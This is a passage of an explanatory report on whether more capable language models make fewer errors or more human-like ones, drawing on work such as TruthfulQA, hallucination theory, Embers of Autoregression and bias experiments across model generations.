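# Do more capable AI models make fewer human errors, or different ones?

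## The two questions and the terms they need

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting piece by piece what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Developers first train the models on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and people make mistakes, some so regularly that psychologists have catalogued them. Models predict better when they have more data, more computing power and better designs. Does better prediction also make their answers more reliable, especially in situations unlike an exam? And when a better model still gets something wrong, does it make the mistake a person would have made, or one that people rarely make?

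The two questions can have different answers. A model may make far fewer mistakes than its predecessor, while a larger share of its remaining mistakes look human. Keeping the questions separate requires some terms, and it helps to start with how the models are made.

### From predicting text to answering questions

*Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, asks the reader to continue the sentence "This document is about Natural Language ...". Someone who knows the field will probably think of "Processing". At every position in a text, a language model similarly predicts what comes next, but it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. *EMTeC* (2024), a study of people's eye movements as they read machine-written text, writes this probability as P<sub>θ</sub>(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub><t</sub>), the probability of token w at position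 t given all the tokens before it. The θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes a loss. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples. To write, the model picks a token from its predicted distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again.

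This loss doesn't measure whether text is true. On a page that contains a common arithmetic mistake, a model achieves a low loss by predicting the mistake. Training yields a distribution over possible continuations, and the preceding text strongly affects which of them are likely. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) discusses the mistaken belief that a model instead reproduces some average of its sources.

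Developers call the result a base model, and few people use one directly. The next stage is post-training, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward outputs that pass a check for correctness, such as mathematical answers or code. These methods may affect errors differently, because a human rater may like an answer that sounds right but is wrong. Developers also use post-training to produce reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. This takes more computing power at the time of use and helps most with mathematics, programming and science.

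Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data or computing power, including the computing power it uses while answering. The loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers scale a model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual approximation, l(N) ∝ N<sup>−α</sup>, where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers estimate from data. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the loss by the same factor. If α were 0.1, that factor would be about 0.79, so the loss would drop by roughly a fifth each time. But the law describes an average over a lot of text, so it doesn't show which mistakes disappear first.

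### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Reliability is broader and covers whether a system succeeds repeatedly, keeps succeeding when circumstances change a little, and signals when it may fail.

An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks over several steps. If two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, one might always succeed on seven and always fail on the other three, while the other succeeds on each task in 70% of its attempts. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but a user can learn which three tasks not to give the first agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a consistency score, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16.

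Consistency is one of four dimensions they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness concerns small changes, such as whether an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" can also handle "end my plan". Predictability includes calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean how bad the failures are, and leave it out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

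### Cognitive bias, systematic error and random error

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm such as logic, probability theory or expected utility. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the first, a person receives 1,000 dollars and must then choose between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a certain gain of 500. In the second, a person receives 2,000 dollars and must then choose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 500. Most people take the certain gain in the first question but gamble in the second.

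The final sums are the same in both versions of the question. The safe option leaves the person with 1,500, and the gamble leaves either 1,000 or 2,000. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person may prefer either option but may not switch because the question is worded in terms of losses rather than gains. Switching is therefore an error only relative to this norm. Bini and colleagues classify a language model's responses to such questions as rational, human-like (matching the majority of people), or neither.

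"Bias" has a second, statistical meaning. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, while one that gives a different reading each time is noisy, as Jason Collins explains in a blog post on *Noise* (2016), by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilograms steps twice on each of three scales. The first reads 74 both times, so its error is entirely systematic. The second reads 66 and 74, which average to the true weight, so its error is entirely random. The third reads 71 and 77, so its error is partly systematic and partly random.

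The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is the spread of the readings around their mean. The first scale gives 16 + 0, the second 0 + 16 and the third 16 + 9. The variance share, the part of the total error that is random, is 0%, 100% and 36%. Hägele and colleagues apply this measure to language models and call it error-incoherence, with a version of the formula for multiple-choice answers. They ask one fixed model the same question, usually at least 30 times, and check whether the wrong answers agree. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can remove much of the random error, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

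An error can be systematic without being human-like, or human-like without being systematic. For example, people who get the capital of Australia wrong often say Sydney. A model that said Paris every time would be making a systematic error that hardly anyone shares. If it instead said Sydney once in ten attempts, the error would be human-like but random.

### Error rate and error composition

The error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong. Error composition is how the wrong answers divide into types. Suppose that an older and a newer model each answer the same 100 questions:

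| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong in the human way | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong in some other way | 30 | 4 |
| Human-like share of the wrong answers | 25% | 60% |

The share of errors that were human-like rose from 25% in the older model to 60% in the newer one, while the number of human-like errors fell from 10 to 6. It would therefore be correct to report either that the newer model's errors have become more human-like or that it makes fewer human-like errors. The share rose because the other errors fell faster, by 87% compared with 40% for human-like errors. Even if all ten of the newer model's errors were human-like, it would only equal the older model's count.

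If a growing share of a model's errors are human-like, that is weak evidence that the model is acquiring human biases. Training may only have removed the less human-like ones first. Stronger evidence would be a rise in the number of human-like errors per 100 questions, so a study that reports only the share, without the error rate, can't settle the question.

### Three meanings of "human-like error"

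The table depends on being able to tell which mistakes are human-like. "Human-like" can mean that a model gives the same wrong answer as people, has difficulty with the same items, or makes the mistake through the same underlying process.

In this report, "human-like error" used without qualification means a wrong answer that people commonly give to the same question, whatever process produced it. This kind of similarity to human error is the easiest to check.

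Finding the same items difficult is a looser match. Researchers often measure it by error consistency, which is how much more two systems succeed and fail on the same items than their accuracies would predict. Two systems that are each right 80% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of items by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so only agreement above that level counts. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) points out that the measure ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a photographed cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for a truck, both are counted only as failures. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) proposed another measure, misclassification agreement, which covers only the items both systems get wrong and measures whether they chose the same wrong label. The paper compares such systems to two students who keep picking the same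 wrong options in an exam and so may share a misunderstanding.

Similar scores don't show that models and people make the same errors. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while all the models could repeat twenty. When the researchers limited models to a store of four short summaries, their scores moved towards the human range, but the pattern of what they forgot did not always become more human.

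The claim about process is much harder to establish. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) illustrates the problem with two clocks that behave identically. Knowing that one is digital does not tell us that the other is. Cognitive scientists separate weak from strong equivalence, a distinction that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) traces to Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent, in Pylyshyn's sense, if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

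A study of visual puzzles shows that a single wrong answer can fit more than one mistaken rule. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They then changed a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle, looking for short programs that would reproduce each wrong grid exactly. They succeeded for about half of the wrong answers, from both people and machines, and found that both groups tended to follow rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. For the human errors they could reproduce, they found a median of two different programs per wrong grid. They acknowledge that a program that produces the same answer doesn't explain how the solver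 arrived at the rule.

Language models can also reach biased answers in ways that people don't, or do less often. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told two models what other people had done, in cases where the behaviour was clearly no evidence of what those people preferred. The models still tended towards the reported behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih attribute this to mimicry and add that a model could learn a bias from scientific papers about it.

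Given enough questions, behaviour alone can establish that people and models give the same wrong answers and find the same items difficult. It can't establish that they share a process, though it can count for or against one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for shared mechanisms because tiny changes of wording trip up both people and models. For example, both can tell that soup gets warmer in one scenario, but both go wrong on soup that stands on a table and gets colder. Matching successes and failures across such pairs are better evidence than a single shared mistake. As evidence against a shared process, Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but it often still does so when researchers remove the task instructions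 or make them misleading, which suggests that it isn't using what the instructions mean.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) say in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a claim about process also needs a stated theory, tasks on which rival theories predict different results, and comparisons between models that differ in design or training, to find which features the match depends on. Studies of a model's internal workings can also help. The steps that a reasoning model writes out can misrepresent what led to the answer, so they are not reliable evidence of process.

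### What makes a situation open-ended

A situation is open-ended to the extent that it has no fixed list of answers, takes many steps, or differs from those the system has encountered before. Most classic bias experiments have none of these features, so evidence is needed to show how far their results apply to open-ended situations.

A match between a model's error and a person's is more informative when there are more possible answers. If a question has one right and one wrong option, a model that errs must give the same wrong answer as the people who err, so the match is uninformative. In the grid puzzles, a solver can go wrong in countless ways, so an identical wrong grid is informative. But removing the answer options can make systematic error impossible to measure. When Hägele and colleagues did this for a set of questions about AI safety, they no longer had a target against which to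 measure systematic error, and could report only how widely the answers varied.

Small error rates compound over many steps. If mistakes are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. The outcome of the other attempts depends on whether the system notices its mistakes and recovers. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the weaknesses of leading systems. They also reported trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems, and an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use.

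### The main positions

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) argue in *Humans in Humans Out* that models which learn from human text come to resemble people in their failures as well as their successes. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors differ in kind from human ones. A third view is that the answer depends on the type of task. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models were more human-like on questions about preferences but more rational on questions about beliefs.

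These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different quantities. The later evidence for convergence, from *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), concerns the share of wrong answers that match human fallacies. Schneier and Sanders focus mostly on where mistakes occur and how confidently a model makes them. A model could commit the same fallacies as people and still make its other mistakes where nobody would think to check. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) go further than convergence and claim that models amplify human bias, and that the bias intensifies from one generation to the next. Because that claim is about the amount of bias, a rising share of human-like errors would not be enough to support it.

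## What theory predicts about a system trained on human text

The way developers train a model gives one reason to expect human errors in its answers, one reason to expect fewer of them than people make, and two reasons to expect errors that people rarely make. Each argument depends on premises that hold in some situations but not others.

### Imitation: a perfect predictor repeats human mistakes

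The imitation argument starts from the loss. Averaged over all the text, the loss on each token becomes the cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[−log p̂(x)]

A language model's training loss is the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a piece of text drawn from the training distribution p and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. By a standard result, this average equals H(p) + D(p‖p̂). The entropy H(p) is the unpredictability that would remain for someone who knew exactly how often people write each thing. D(p‖p̂) measures how far the model's probabilities are from those frequencies, and is zero only when the two are the same. The loss therefore can't fall below H(p), and it equals H(p) only if the model reproduces what people write at the rate they write it.

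The other premise is that people write down their mistakes. Suppose that 70% of the people who write an answer to a question get it right, and 30% give the same wrong answer. A model that assigns the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, which is the entropy of the answers. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is large whenever the text contains the mistake. Training would move the second model towards the first, so it would become less truthful as it got better at predicting the text.

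Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called the resulting errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that have a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrasted these with a multiplication error by GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, which gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 (the product is 152,643). GPT-3 made this error because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough, not because people commonly write that answer. They expected larger models to make fewer errors of this kind but more imitative falsehoods.

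To test whether language models repeat human falsehoods, TruthfulQA uses 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant who could search the web. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

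The smallest model's reply counted as true, as did "No comment", so small models could score well by saying nothing useful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not give empty answers. The choice of questions could also explain the trend, because Lin and colleagues had discarded some that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But they found the same trend in a different family of models, which they had not used to choose questions. Larger models also did better when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. They acknowledge that it is harder to rule out some weakness, unrelated to imitation, in how the models handle the questions' meaning. Their main results come from 2021 models, before today's post-training, so they are evidence about text prediction rather than about current products.

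One objection to the imitation argument is that predictions depend on the preceding text. Mistakes about the heart are presumably less common after the opening of a cardiology textbook than after a forum post, so a perfect predictor's error rate would depend on the kind of writer the prompt suggests. The argument also assumes that people write down their mistakes, which they don't always do. When an irrelevant number skews someone's estimate, the error appears in text only if the estimate is written down. Texts about a famous fallacy also often explain the right answer.

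### Averaging: the most likely answer removes independent errors

Even a model that has learned human frequencies exactly doesn't have to answer at those frequencies. A setting called temperature controls how it picks from its predicted distribution. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the model picks answers as often as it learned them, and as the temperature approaches zero it always picks the most likely one. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, each a single token, this changes how often the model is right:

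| What people answer | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% wrong | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% share one fallacy | 40% | 31% | 2% | 0% |

The most common answer is right whenever more people give the right answer than any single wrong one, even if most people are wrong. It is right every time if 70% of people are right, and wrong every time if 60% share a fallacy. If 20% of people know the answer and the other 80% split evenly among twenty wrong ones, each wrong answer gets 4%, so the right answer is still the most common.

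Always giving the most common human answer can reduce the total number of errors while increasing the number that people share. Suppose a test has 80 questions that 70% of people answer correctly, with the rest scattered over many wrong answers, and 20 questions on which 60% of people share a fallacy and the other 40% are right. A typical person makes 36 errors, 12 of them from the shared fallacy. A model that always picks the most common answer makes 20 errors, all from the shared fallacy. Such a model could therefore appear to amplify human bias even if it had learned perfectly how often people give each answer.

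Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved when a model can outperform everyone it learned from, and tested the result on chess. In their idealised setting, a model that has learned perfectly from several players gives each move the average of the probabilities those players give it. If it picks moves at those frequencies, its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes it pick the most probable moves more often, which has an effect like a majority vote. The model can then beat the best player if, and only if, the most probable moves are better on average than that player's.

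They then trained models on records of games from the online chess server Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw only the moves and results, without the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

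The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 with added noise, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. Averaging removes the mistakes that differ between players and leaves those they share. Zhang and colleagues claim only that a model can remove errors in this way, and say that this is no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

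Outside chess, independent errors may be uncommon. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that non-experts often share misconceptions. In a simulation, the researchers trained a small language model on statements about fictional people and places from 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20% of the facts. At a temperature of zero, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. But the experts' errors were independent by design, and a vote can't correct a misconception that most voters hold.

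Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model could do better than its sources. First, a model can benefit if people write more about what they know. Suppose 40 out of 100 people know some point of law and the other 60 share a misconception about it. If those who know write about it three times as often, the training text contains 120 correct statements for every 60 wrong ones, so the most common answer is right even though most people are wrong. Second, a model can combine facts that no single writer knew all of. A survey of what people believe therefore only imperfectly predicts what a model will say. Shared errors should survive mainly on subjects where the people who are wrong also do most of the writing.

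### Guessing: false answers from true text

Explanations based on imitation and averaging both attribute a model's mistakes to mistakes in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if all the text were true. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

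The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It uses a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. We can apply this test to any language model by counting a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

If the model accepts a tenth of the falsehoods, each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will produce one of them at least a tenth of the time. The model may also reject some true statements, because it gives them too little probability. In a calibrated model, the total probability of everything below the threshold matches how often such statements occur in the training text. True statements are few compared with falsehoods and can't take up much of that probability, so most of it goes to falsehoods. Adding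 the two effects together gives

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is how often the model produces a falsehood, err<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is the miscalibration at the threshold. The factor of 2 appears because falsehoods and true statements each make up only half of the test. Training to lower the loss tends to keep δ small, since otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

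The bound is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's, and each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is about equal to the share of observations seen only once. The limit applies to any method that learns from the same data, so adding parameters doesn't remove it. More text can help with a particular fact by repeating it, but it also adds people who are mentioned only once.

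Other errors arise because a model can't yet represent the task well, and these should disappear as models improve. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the letters and counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists after post-training because of the way tests are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is slightly better than the zero for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score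 only above 90% confidence. The birthday guess would then have an expected score of about minus nine.

Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but a made-up birthday isn't a wrong answer that people commonly give. The invented date should also change between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's did. Taking the most common of many answers would not help here, because nothing the model has learned favours the true date. Differences between the answers could still show that the model is guessing.

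The theorem doesn't make falsehoods inevitable. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums on a calculator and decline to answer anything else. It would never be wrong, but it would predict text poorly. The bound therefore applies to base models, and post-training can reduce falsehoods by departing from the probabilities that minimise the loss. Access to a search engine also helps, but the usual grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

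The theory also leaves out mistakes that a model imitates from its training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, counts any statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of the source documents. A popular misconception in those documents would therefore count as a fact. The 2025 version assumes that the training text contains no errors, with the caveat that real text may push error rates higher. Because of this omission, neither version can show whether guesses or human misconceptions make up more of a model's errors.

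### Rarity: errors that follow the probability of the text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that being trained to predict text influences everything a language model does, much as people suffer from back pain partly because the mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse when the right answer is improbable text. They expected improbable inputs to have a smaller effect.

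The prediction about answers follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), where the first factor measures how well the output fits the input and the second how common the output is overall. When a task has only one possible answer, the second factor should not matter, because every other output has a fit of zero. But a model estimates fit imperfectly, so wrong outputs keep some probability, and more common ones keep more. For example, a model might give the right reading of a coded sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong reading a fit of 0.05, when the wrong reading is a hundred times as common in ordinary text. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong reading.

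McCoy and colleagues tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave GPT-4, a leading model at the time, encoded versions of ordinary sentences and of sentences with improbable or scrambled words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences but only 13% of the improbable ones. In one case the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 produced "Annabeth" and "Prophetic" instead of "Annathon" and "Copyright". When asked to reverse a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was a probable sentence and 53% accurate if it was not.

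How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 did much better on ciphers that shift letters by 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than on ciphers that shift them by two. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

People also feel a pull towards probable text, as when they misread an unusual word as a familiar one. But someone who has worked out how to decode a shift of 13 can use the same method for a shift of two, so a person's success on the first cipher is good evidence of success on the second, which was not the case for GPT-4.

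McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for models, not that models can't solve them, and they mostly used simple prompts. A model that works through the steps might avoid this difficulty, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

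The effect of task frequency was weaker. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. A difference reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when the words to be sorted all began with the same letter, the model did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. On some tasks, it was almost equally accurate on both versions but wrote many more reasoning tokens for the rare one. One such task was forming acronyms, where it was right 100% of the time using first letters and 99.9% using second letters.

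Much stronger reasoning models have appeared since 2024, so the percentages for o1-preview are out of date. The pattern suggests that as models improve, this sort of error becomes limited to harder problems and can't be detected on tests where models score close to 100%. Clearer instructions can also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) automatically generated prompts that described a strategy for the task, and found that they improved accuracy most on the less common shifts. The paper suggests that the prompts helped models handle letters that shift past the end of the alphabet.

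A model's preference for common answers matters most when the evidence is weak, so researchers can expose it by removing the evidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does this with ciphers whose text gives no meaningful reason to prefer one shift over another. The model's answers then reflect its prior preference.

### What rewards should do to human-like errors

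Post-training adds rewards to the prediction objective, and their effect on human-like errors should depend on their source. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers share a fallacy, and each approves the answer they believe, the wrong answer gets 60% approval and the right one gets 40%. Training on those ratings should strengthen the fallacy, even if most of the training text gave the right answer. If the raters are experts or have time to check, training should weaken the fallacy.

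Training on human approval should therefore remove the misconceptions that raters recognise and preserve or strengthen those they share. The first half of this prediction has some support. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training, including training on human ratings, reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Many people recognise these as mistakes. A subtle error in reasoning about probability is harder to remove this way, because a rater may make it too.

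Rewards from an automatic check don't depend on raters' beliefs. If the check is correct, a popular wrong answer gets no more reward than an unpopular one, so training should reduce human-like errors along with other errors. But it doesn't directly correct errors on questions without a checkable answer. A check that gives no credit for "I don't know" also encourages guessing, as an exam with the same scoring does.

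Rewarding answers that pass a check can also correct mistakes that averaging can't. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it picked the most likely token at each step, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, a single random attempt at one of these problems succeeded about 23.5% of the time on average, and the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each. The right answers were therefore already among its possible outputs, and training made them more likely. The paper also found that longer training can produce modest real gains in reasoning.

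If checked rewards mostly make existing answers more likely, they can overturn a common fallacy only where the model already produces the right answer some of the time. Minority answers in the training text matter for this reason. A choice of the most common answer discards them, whereas a checked reward can promote them. Experiments that compare models at different stages of training can test these predictions, which differ by type of error:

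| Type of error | Human-like? | As text prediction improves | With approval rewards | With checked rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception that dominates the text | Yes | Persists or grows | Falls if raters recognise it, otherwise persists or grows | Falls where answers can be checked |
| Mistakes that people make independently | Individually, but scattered | Falls if the model picks the most likely answer | Falls if raters notice them | Falls |
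| Guess at a fact seen once or never | Rarely | Falls only if the text repeats the fact | May grow if confident answers please raters | May grow if "I don't know" earns nothing |
| Pull towards common text or tasks | Partly | Falls, but remains on hard cases | No clear prediction | Falls, but remains on hard cases |
| Skill not yet learned, such as long multiplication | Rarely | Falls | Falls if raters notice the mistake | Falls |

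## Classic bias experiments repeated on successive models

Psychologists have published many questions that most people get wrong in the same way, and researchers can give these questions to language models. Newer and larger models should make fewer of these errors if greater capability removes them, but some errors should persist or even grow if the imitation argument is right.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

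The early studies disagreed. In 2023, Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 for six biases described by Kahneman and Tversky and found three, according to the summary in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026). One was the framing effect, in which the wording of the options affects the choice. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Errors fell as the models grew, and GPT-4 got more than 90% of the answers right.

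Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) also found irrational answers, but many differed from the ones people give. For example, the models made arithmetic mistakes, or reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, attribute the disagreement between these studies partly to differences in the models and tests.

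Even a single model's results depended on the test. GPT-3.5 did better than people on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, but other researchers found that it showed anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Researchers therefore need to ask different models the same questions to measure change over time.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues asked twelve models the same sixteen questions. They tested three models from each of four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama): a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in 2022 and the others in 2023 and 2024. All are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

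Six of the questions are about preferences, such as how someone weighs losses against gains or money now against money later. The other ten are about beliefs and have right answers based on logic, probability theory or known facts. One tests for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Bini and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model to each question.

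One preference question is the choice described earlier, which presents the same final sums first as gains and then as losses. Bini and colleagues put both versions in one prompt and told the model to treat them as completely separate. They classed choosing the safe option in both versions as rational, and choosing the safe gain but gambling on the losses as human-like. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like answers in all 100 attempts. Llama 3 70B chose the safe option in both versions, also in all 100 attempts.

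Averaging the answers of the four large models over the questions of each type gives these shares:

| | Preferences: rational | Human-like | Other | Beliefs: rational | Human-like | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 47% | 1% | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6% | 61% | 33% | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 81% | 17% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39% | 49% | 12% | 51% | 48% | 1% |

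Older and smaller models did worse on beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On preferences, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question out of six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across all four families, Bini and colleagues estimated the following changes, in percentage points:

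| | Newer compared with older | Larger compared with smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: rational answers | −23 | −33 |
| Preferences: human-like answers | +27 | +22 (not statistically significant) |
| Beliefs: rational answers | +41 | +24 |
| Beliefs: human-like answers | −33 | −16 |

The number of human-like errors on the belief questions therefore fell, which is stronger evidence than a change in their share. Most of the remaining errors were human-like. Of the four large models' 4,000 answers to these questions, 795 were wrong, and 692 of those (87%) were the answer that most people give. But all 692 came from nine combinations of model and question, and some questions may offer few other ways to be wrong.

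In 52 of the 64 combinations of large model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same category. Most of the errors were therefore systematic, and asking again would not have removed them. Because the answers varied so little, 100 answers to a question reveal little more than a few would. So the trends rest on six preference questions and ten belief questions, even though the models gave thousands of answers.

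Another weakness of the comparison by size is that Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). The two Llama 3 models allow a better comparison, because they have similar designs and training data and differ mainly in size, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

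Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find the right answers to belief questions. They didn't test either explanation. Developers had trained all twelve models on human ratings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those ratings from the effects of other changes between versions.

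### Forecasts and investments

Two further experiments used tasks closer to financial work. The first asked for forecasts of a series in which part of each value carries over to the next:

x<sub>t</sub> = μ + ρx<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

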